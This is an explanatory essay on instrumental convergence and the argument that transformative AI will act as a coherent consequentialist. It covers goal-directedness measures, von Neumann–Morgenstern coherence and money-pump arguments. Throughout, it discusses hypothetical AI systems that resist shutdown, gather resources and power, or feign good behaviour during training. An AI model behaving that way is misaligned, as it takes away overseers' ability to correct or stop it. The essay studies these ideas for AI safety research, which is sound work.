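# Instrumental convergence and the claim that transformative AI will behave as a coherent consequentialist

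## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some goals help with so many other goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them. The usual example is staying in existence, since an agent can rarely advance its aims once it is gone. Some AI safety theorists combine this thesis with a stronger claim, that any AI able to transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution will behave roughly as though it chose its actions consistently and for their consequences. They call such a system a "coherent consequentialist". They expect it to have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and keep its options open, whether or not its developers gave it the goals they intended, and whatever mechanism produces its behaviour.

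The claim breaks into four premises. A critic can reject any one of them while accepting those before it.

1. Transformative results are hard to reach. Ending most cancers or automating most of an economy means getting past a long series of obstacles, many of which nobody can list beforehand.
2. Reaching a hard result reliably takes steering towards it. Something has to register that the present course is failing and change the actions so that the result still comes about.
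3. Whatever steers well can be described as a coherent consequentialist. An observer can predict what it does by supposing that it has a stable ranking of outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks highest.
4. Such a system has reason to seek convergent means, the things that are useful for nearly any outcome.

Two words in this list are especially important. One is "reliably". People sometimes achieve large results by luck, without steering towards them, as Alexander Fleming did when a stray mould killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. But it took more than a decade and a great deal of directed effort by other people to turn that mould into a drug that hospitals could buy, and the premise is about this directed effort.

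The other word is "reason". A surgeon has a reason to steal a scarce drug that her patient needs, but almost no surgeon does it, because other considerations outweigh that reason. So the four premises alone do not imply that a transformative AI *will* grab resources or resist being switched off. That prediction requires the further assumption that nothing else in the system's goals or training outweighs the incentive. Defenders of the claim often assume this, at least for very capable systems.

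### Why alignment and internal design are supposed not to matter

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the alignment problem as, roughly, making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". An AI that met this standard could still have a use for power and self-preservation. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to end malaria, and the AI's only aim is to do so in the way the ministry has in mind. It needs laboratories, data and money, and it cannot finish the job if someone switches it off in the second month. These needs come from the difficulty of the task, and they would be much the same if the goal were a bad one.

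Alignment changes which methods the system would refuse to use and what it would do with the resources it gained. An AI that gave enough weight to human consent would apply for the money instead of stealing it, and would let the ministry switch it off. Defenders of the claim can accept all of this. They argue that the restraint has to come from something other than the task, because the task itself gives the AI an incentive to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Some go further and say that an AI that showed no such tendency in any form would be too weak to do what its makers wanted.

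The independence from internal design rests on a distinction between what a system does and how it does it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes consequentialist reasoning in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. A consequentialist reasoner forecasts what would follow from each available action, ranks the forecasts, and takes the action whose forecast ranks highest. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does this within the game. Other systems get similar results without forecasting. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because natural selection preserved the genes of spiders whose webs had caught prey. A program that learned the video game Pong by trial and error may just repeat the moves that used to win. Yudkowsky calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist".

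The claim about transformative AI covers both sorts because it uses "consequentialist" in a behavioural sense. A system counts as consequentialist if it reliably produces certain outcomes despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Many defenders of the claim expect the first very powerful AIs to be messy internally, with no component that an engineer could identify as the goal.

The claim is probably not fully independent of assumptions about a system's internals. Yudkowsky notes that the difference between the two sorts of system shows up when circumstances change, as when humans started using birth control and natural selection did not immediately adjust. A system that only repeats past successes steers well while the world stays the same. But by the first premise, transformative tasks are full of situations nobody has met before, so a system that handles them must be able to respond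 to new facts in some general way, which is a modest assumption about its internals.

Consequentialist behaviour describes what something does, good or bad. It is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A burglar who watches a house for a week, learns when the owners go out and brings the right tools shows a lot of consequentialist behaviour, and so does a strict believer in moral rules who is organising a wedding.

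### What counts as transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. The rougher of his two definitions is AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A spelling corrector on a billion phones would fall far short of this definition despite its wide use.

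His more detailed definition lists three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

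Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress that it had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology" or a "fourth industrial revolution".

*Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, contrasts the term with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", which refer to what an AI can do, whereas "transformative" refers to its effects on the world. This contrast holds for Karnofsky's rough definition but less well for his detailed one, whose first two conditions concern what AI systems are capable of. Karnofsky notes that systems able to do research unaided might in practice work alongside human scientists. Neither definition sets conditions on how the AI is designed. Karnofsky allows for AI that lacks consciousness, emotions and many human abilities, and that outperforms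 people in only a few fields.

Karnofsky's definition does not require transformative AI to be an agent with goals, so the claim that it will pursue goals is not true by definition and could turn out false. On his account, a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as transformative if it sped up discovery enough. The two sides dispute whether such a system would have to behave like a consequentialist.

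### Goals, utility and expected utility

A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. In an example from Yudkowsky, a traveller goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later, not out of any love of airports. Being in Oxford is probably instrumental too, perhaps to seeing a friend, which the traveller may want for its own sake. Such chains can link very different activities. In another of his examples, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk.

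Instrumental goals are often easier to guess than final ones. Someone who finds a wallet in the street can be fairly sure that the owner wants it back without knowing anything about the owner's plans, because money and a driving licence help with almost any plan. Tarsney makes the general point that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still say something about its instrumental goals, provided the agent is minimally competent at matching means to ends.

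To say what "competent" means here, theorists use the idea of utility, a number that stands for how highly an agent ranks an outcome. It need not measure pleasure, and it need not be selfish: an agent can assign high utility to the welfare of strangers, or to paperclips. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent compares them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

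EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

In this formula, a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The sum runs over all possible outcomes.

A man deciding whether to carry an umbrella assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with his hands free, 8 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. The chance of rain is 10 per cent, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Taking it gives him 8 whatever the weather, so he leaves it. If the chance of rain rises to 30 per cent, leaving it has an expected utility of 7, and he takes it.

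The example also shows why ranking the outcomes is not enough. Suppose his sister ranks the three outcomes in the same order but hardly minds carrying an umbrella, so she gives that outcome 9.5. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, she takes her umbrella and he leaves his. How much an agent prefers one outcome to another affects what it should do under uncertainty, which is why Yudkowsky says that a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns such a number to each outcome.

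The word "coherent" in the claim usually means that utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the system's choices always have the highest expected utility available. The system need not calculate anything. Tarsney assumes coherence in order to study instrumental convergence, but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". It places no limit on what the agent wants, but it restricts how the agent chooses. The usual argument for it is that agents who violate it expose themselves to sure losses, but Tarsney is sceptical of that argument.

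### Where the claim came from

The modern discussion starts with *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro posted on his website in November 2007 and published in a conference volume the following February (Omohundro, 2008). He argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still be harmful, because certain "drives" would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined a drive as a tendency that is present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his thesis is about how such systems behave by default. The abstract also contains a version of the coherence premise, since Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and come to represent them as utility functions.

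In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim more carefully, in the version most later writers quote. As Tarsney reports it, a convergent instrumental goal is one whose attainment would raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. This is much weaker than Omohundro's claim about "any design". Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that intelligence has no built-in connection to any particular final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have humane aims. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both ideas to a much wider public. Tarsney observes that neither Omohundro's paper nor Bostrom's 2012 paper makes much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers made it central, reasoning that resources, information and survival are all ways of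 being able to bring things about.

The full claim about transformative AI, with all four premises, owes more to Yudkowsky's writings of the 2010s than to Omohundro or Bostrom. They had mostly asked what a goal-directed AI would do, while Yudkowsky asked why a powerful AI would be goal-directed at all. He answered that goal-directedness is what makes an AI useful. On Arbital he wrote that most of an AI's impact would come from being a good enough consequentialist, or from solving the same problems that consequentialists solve. He also promoted the argument from sure losses mentioned above.

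### What hangs on it

If the claim is true, people can predict something important about the risk from transformative AI before anyone knows how to build it, and without knowing its architecture, its training data or even its goals. The argument both appeals to people and makes them suspicious because it concludes so much from so little information.

The claim, if true, would also make it harder to build safer AI by avoiding consequentialism. Several proposals try to do this, for instance by building an "oracle" that only answers questions, or a system that only imitates people. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that people who want an oracle tend to want it to produce plans, which humans then carry out, and that a system that imitates a human planner must represent the planning somewhere. He concludes that such research is harder than it sounds, but not that it is doomed.

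Tarsney says that an argument for catastrophe also needs two further premises. The first is that developers cannot be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Still, a lot of writing about AI risk relies on the consequentialist picture. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* discusses two well-known stories, one in which an AI feigns good behaviour during training and one in which it seeks reward at any cost. It argues that both depend on an assumption of "Consequentialist Planning" and that the arguments for that assumption are unconvincing.

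Some critics of the claim deny that capable systems need to be coherent consequentialists. One objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so calling a system a maximiser predicts nothing about it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* includes this objection but concludes, as its title shows, that coherence arguments do favour goal-directed behaviour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* explores another possibility, that an AI might act on something closer to virtue or rules than on a concern for long-term outcomes, at least where it has a chance to go rogue.

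Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the disagreement in a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He described the idea that an AI will pursue a single coherent goal as a hidden assumption of the pessimists. *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that the idea is "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than an assumption.

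Other critics question whether a transformation has to come from an agent at all. Karnofsky defines transformative AI only by the size of the transition it brings about. Many separate tools and services, each doing a limited job for whoever pays for it, might together produce a transition that large, and so might a long run of economic and social changes that nobody directs. The agricultural revolution seems to have happened in roughly this way, since no early farmer set out to bring it about. If AI changed the world like this, the theorists could be right about how capable agents behave, but there might be no such agent behind the change.

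## What it means to behave like a coherent consequentialist

Defenders of the claim that transformative AI will behave as a coherent consequentialist need a definition of the term that excludes thermostats but includes some imperfect reasoners. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but nobody worries that it will stop people from switching it off. If the definition includes thermostats, the claim is easy to defend but predicts very little. The claim is false if the definition includes only perfect reasoners that never miss an opportunity, because no physical system will ever qualify.

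### Predicting, ranking and choosing

The strict definition is Yudkowsky's, in which a system predicts outcomes, ranks them and chooses its action by the ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, it ranks actions by expected utility:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a* is the action it takes, and "argmax" means whichever action a makes the sum largest.

Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, will try to make itself smarter. Arbital lists the assumptions behind this prediction. The AI can forecast what happens if it improves itself and if it does not, and it forecasts more paperclips if it does. It ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips and acts on the ranking. If any of these assumptions fails, so does the prediction. For example, a paperclip maximiser that knows nothing about computers cannot forecast that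 a faster one would lead to more paperclips, so it has no reason to look for one.

A system can do all this without going through every possible action. For example, it can use backward chaining, where it starts from the desired outcome and looks for something that would bring it about, then for something that would bring *that* about, until it reaches a step it can take now. Someone who has to be at a wedding in Lisbon on Saturday works back to a flight on Friday, then to buying a ticket tonight.

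### The behavioural version

Transformative AI does not exist yet, so nobody can look inside it for these steps. Defenders of the claim therefore mostly rely on the behavioural sense of the word, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does when he writes about what an AI "wants".

*The ground of optimization* makes this sense more exact by defining an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a much larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall, the builders put it back up, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a small nudge.

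By this definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimizing system. The essay accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand and how large they can be. A fence halfway down the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the fence. If premise one is right, transformative AI would have to be at the robot's end of this scale.

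The behavioural version places almost no constraints on a system's internals. A tree keeps growing towards its full height after someone cuts off a few branches, but no part of the tree directs the growth. The system doesn't have to predict anything either. An air conditioner makes no predictions, though the engineers who designed it did. Yudkowsky's "pseudoconsequentialist" systems therefore qualify too. Besides the spider and the Pong program, he mentions a rat that has learned a maze and may just repeat the turns that led to food before. To tell whether the rat has memorised its turns or knows where the food is, an observer would have to block the usual corridor.

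Yudkowsky also suspects that optimizing hard enough for results eventually tends to produce the strict kind of consequentialist. Natural selection does not look ahead, but it produced humans, who do. This is a single case that took billions of years, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not how often to expect it.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defended describing systems by their goals without looking inside them. He distinguished several ways to predict what something will do. One can work from its physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. One can work from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or one can take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the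 thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance can be very efficient. In one of Dennett's stories, a woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction only by calculating the path of every vehicle at every junction on the way.

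The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but attributing a goal to something is justified only if it lets people predict things they could not otherwise have predicted so easily. Dennett considers the lectern in front of him, which one could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He argues that this description has no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

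Dennett argues that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then works is an objective fact, so goals are not a matter of taste. He also thinks that the behaviour of a versatile system reveals a lot about its internals. A simple thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank or a train. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would need a far more complicated internal structure, which would suit almost no job except heating rooms. This is another reason to doubt that the claim about transformative AI is fully independent of internal design.

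### Three things called coherence

The word "coherent" adds a further requirement, and writers on AI use it for at least three different properties.

Most defenders of the claim have preference coherence in mind, which requires a single set of utilities that fits all of a system's choices. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the utility of apples would have to be larger than itself. But a farmer with these tastes could spend thirty years building an orchard, replanting after every frost. He would lack preference coherence but have steadiness of pursuit, which means keeping to one target over a long task despite obstacles.

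An AI can also have coherent preferences without being steady. If an AI assistant always prefers cheaper offers to more expensive ones and sooner ones to later ones, however its user words the question, its preferences may be perfectly coherent. But it lacks steadiness if it loses track of the user's instructions halfway through a three-week negotiation.

Error consistency is different again. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic used "incoherence" for the share of a model's errors that comes from random variation between attempts rather than from mistakes it makes every time. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of their work, points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no random variation and so counts as extremely coherent. Such a model has error consistency but pursues nothing. The critique also gives the example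 of a hypothetical model whose random error is 0.001 and whose systematic error is 0.000001. It scores as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is random, yet it hardly ever goes wrong and might be very good at achieving its goals. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

The claim about transformative AI requires steadiness of pursuit and at least some preference coherence, but not error consistency, because an AI could make its few mistakes at random and still complete a long project.

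### Measuring goal-directedness

Dennett's test depends on how useful a description in terms of goals is, and two groups have tried to turn it into a number. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let two sets of models compete to predict what a system does. Their system is a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the experimenters choose its moves. Each agent model assumes that the triangle is heading for one particular balloon and usually takes a best move towards it. The device models have no goals. Each is a table that gives a move for every combination of what is in front of the triangle and which way it last went. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent:

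P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the triangle's actual moves under the agent models taken together, and M_d is the same probability under the device models. In the formula, both explanations start out equally likely.

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability of its moves is 11.31 under the agent models (M_g) and 18.16 under the device models (M_d). The moves are therefore e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940, times as probable under the agent models, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, its moves are more than 200 million times as probable under the device models. The device models also fit better when it turns at every wall. When it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the agent models still fit better,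 because the balloon is so hard to reach that getting there by reflex is unlikely. If the triangle sets off for one balloon and then changes to another, the agent models fit better only if they allow for changes of goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They do not want to assume that a goal-directed system is perfect, so they consider every level of competence. For a single choice, their model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. If β is 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. Their score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the value of β that predicts the real behaviour best:

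MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(action) − log(1/n) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the actions the system actually takes. For longer tasks, the terms for each decision are summed.

In the standard example, cheese is either to a mouse's left or to its right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, since e^(log 2) is 2, e^(−log 2) is 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average log-probability of this model's predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the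 time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative and the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident.

For the same reason, a program scores lower on a goal that is easy to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues put a program on a windy grid beside a cliff and enlarged its goal area from one square to four. Its score for that goal fell as the area grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it.

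They also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An observer then cannot tell from behaviour whether the system wants the earlier outcome for its own sake or as a means to the later one. For example, an AI that needed a budget for every part of its work might behave just like an AI that wanted the budget for its own sake.

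Neither method gives a definitive answer, because both depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability depends on the observer's background knowledge, and MEG depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any system with fixed behaviour gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it does, so measuring a chatbot against its own text would reveal nothing. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system steers towards, the score can be misleadingly low.

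Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and they point out that its behaviour on the grid fits all three. They also argue that if a second mouse is added, so that the best move for each depends on the other, the calculation soon becomes too large to do in practice. Dennett's point about objectivity answers some of this, because one can predict that a mouse will go round a barrier without knowing exactly what it wants on the other side. But the exact goal can matter a lot for instrumental convergence. An AI that wants a factory to make a profit and one that wants it to make as much profit as possible might behave identically for a year, but the second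 would have a use for far more money.

Another problem is that a system may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason to examine a model's internal representations alongside its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard describe another approach, in which Everitt and colleagues first test what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

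### Five test cases

The thermostat barely passes the behavioural test. It brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but it does nothing if the boiler runs out of fuel. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put it on a "knife edge" because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" describe it about equally simply. A thermostat has so few ways of acting that it could not seek convergent means even if they would be useful to it.

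A chess program that searches ahead passes the strict test, and a very good one also gets past almost every obstacle its opponent can create. Arbital argues that as such programs improve, descriptions like "it tries to control the centre" stop being useful wherever they conflict with "it makes the moves that will win". One reader there doubted this and imagined two superhuman programs, one daring and one cautious, that an expert could still tell apart by their style. Knowing that a program aims to win might predict the result of each game without predicting everything about how it plays. A chess program ranks only board positions, so it has no reason to protect its power supply. Premise four therefore needs a consequentialist whose predictions and preferences cover the wider world, which Yudkowsky calls cross-domain consequentialism.

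A giant look-up table could in principle list every situation an AI could ever face, with the action a brilliant planner would take in each. The table would do no planning, but judged by behaviour it would be as much a consequentialist as the planner, and "it wants to win" would be a much shorter description of that behaviour than the table itself. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that proposes moves. It plays at a high level without searching ahead, and its goal is much easier to state than its long list of weights. But nobody could build the giant table. One that covered every possible series of 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system has to work out most of its responses when the situation arises. The table shows that the behavioural definition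 does not logically require planning, but it gives no reason to think a capable AI could be built without it.

The question-answerer that writes plans on request is the hardest case. Suppose a city asks it for a plan to end homelessness. If the plan fails, the AI does nothing, because its task ended when it delivered the plan. On its own, it does not steer the city. But if officials return every month with the latest figures and ask for a new plan, they and the AI together behave like the builders in the chamber. The plans may well recommend convergent means, such as a larger budget and protection from political interference, because these help with the task, but the AI need not have any tendency to keep itself running. Premise four could therefore hold for the plans but not for the program that writes them, at least if the program chooses its answers based on how well they fit the question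 rather than on what happens after people read them.

A company can overcome many kinds of obstacles. It replaces suppliers that go bankrupt and managers who resign, and people who know nothing about its organisation can predict that it will keep trying to make money. Yet no single mind is in charge, and its departments may work against one another. In a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader suggests that Google is more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent in the sense that its parts work together less well. Companies still collect money, information and political influence, which are useful in almost any business. If a company counts as a coherent consequentialist, then a system can be fairly incoherent in this sense and still seek convergent means.

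### How much "roughly" concedes

Defenders of the claim say only that transformative AI will behave *roughly* like a coherent consequentialist, and Grace shows how much depends on that word. She defines a utility maximiser as something that always does whatever maximises a particular utility function, given its beliefs. She calls anything that pushes towards certain outcomes without meeting this standard a "pseudo-agent". Every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent, because maximising utility perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation.

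Grace places pseudo-agents on a spectrum, with a basic thermostat at one end. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows might come next. At the far end is a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks there may be many useful systems that are *less* like maximisers than people are, and she calls these weak pseudo-agents. One could be a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would usually leave the house tidy, but it would not look for new ways to tidy it and would not tend to become more coherent.

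Grace's central argument is that a tendency to bring about an outcome does not imply a tendency to take every good opportunity to bring it about. She imagines AIs that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they do not invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brains, because their makers did not design them for that sort of behaviour. She also doubts that businesses would want anything much closer to a maximiser, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She offers this point as minor, anecdotal evidence, and it does seem weak, because businesses also pay a great deal for people who can solve problems that no rule covers, which the house-tidying robot is bad at. It is much harder to say whether something like the Walmart AIs could do the work of a transformative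 AI.

The word "roughly" can therefore be read too loosely. If the thermostat and the tidying robot count as roughly coherent consequentialists, then transformative AI almost certainly will too, but premise four no longer follows, since neither machine has any tendency to gather resources. If only systems close to the far end of the spectrum count, premise four looks strong but premise three becomes doubtful. The argument probably needs "roughly" to mean that a transformative AI will often find and use effective routes to its goal that nobody designed it to use. People and companies already do this, and it requires much less than perfect maximisation.

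On this reading, the claim can be false. Critics point out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but a function made up afterwards, like the desires of Dennett's lectern, predicts nothing new. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the supposed goal in terms of results in the world and excluding the system's own actions. A fair test of the claim would do the same. It would name the result beforehand, put new obstacles in the system's way, and check whether assuming that the system will find some way to bring about the result predicts its behaviour better than a list of its habits does. The claim would fail if AIs like Grace's Walmart managers transformed the economy while still ignoring effective methods outside their usual way of working.

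## Does avoiding bad trades force coherence?

Premise three treats whatever steers well as a coherent consequentialist. The best-known argument for this is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which means passing up an alternative that is never worse and sometimes better by its own preferences. On this argument, very capable agents don't keep throwing away things they want, so they will choose as though they maximised expected utility.

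Omohundro gave a version of this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later did much to spread it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. According to the argument from waste, the AI needs to care only about what it would lose by violating expected utility theory, not about the theory itself.

### A money pump

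Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it likes better. It starts with A and 100 dollars. A trader offers it C in return for A and a dollar, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another dollar to swap B for A. The agent now has A again, but only 97 dollars. After thirty-three rounds of these three trades, it has A and one dollar.

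Every swap looked like an improvement when the agent made it. The loss appears only when one compares the end with the beginning, since the agent could have refused every offer and kept both A and its 100 dollars. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the same example with an apple, a pear and a quince, and adds that money can buy all three fruits. This detail matters because if the agent had no use for money, losing it would not leave the agent worse off by its own preferences.

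The money pump works on agents with circular preferences, but maximising expected utility requires much more than avoiding circles. For example, an investor who always picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad can rank all her options in a single order, so the trader cannot lead her round in a circle. But she doesn't maximise expected utility, because she ignores how likely the worst result is. The argument needs further conditions on preferences to rule her out.

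### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated such conditions in the 1940s. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
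- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same third lottery. For any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

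The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) × u(o).

The cautious investor violates continuity because she refuses any gamble that could result in death, however small the chance and however good the prize.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais invented. In the first choice, one option is a million dollars for certain. The other is an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million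 in the second. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would mean that

0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing),

and the second would mean exactly the reverse. No utility function allows both. Grace, in her essay for AI Impacts, describes humans as "insistently incoherent" on this problem.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. An agent that faces ten possible outcomes has 45 pairs to compare. If its preferences are transitive, ranking the ten outcomes is enough to give its choice in every pair. There are also infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine its choices among them. The numbers can be anything, so the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes the agent values. It also doesn't involve traders, losses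 or dominated strategies.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that this gap had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Writers on AI often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and concluded that none proves this.

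Several of these theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, have the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They show that certain axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility, but not that an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms. Other theorems do involve sure losses but restrict only what an agent believes. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. This gives him a good reason to correct his probabilities, but it doesn't restrict his preferences.

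The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding bad trades forces coherence. It shows that, under certain conditions, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

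Money-pump arguments can still support the axioms even though they aren't theorems. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments depend on assumptions about how agents behave, and that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. So the dispute is mostly about completeness.

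An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses something when it has to. This is because it can lack a preference between two options in two different ways. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile once a dollar is added to it. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent that has one cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

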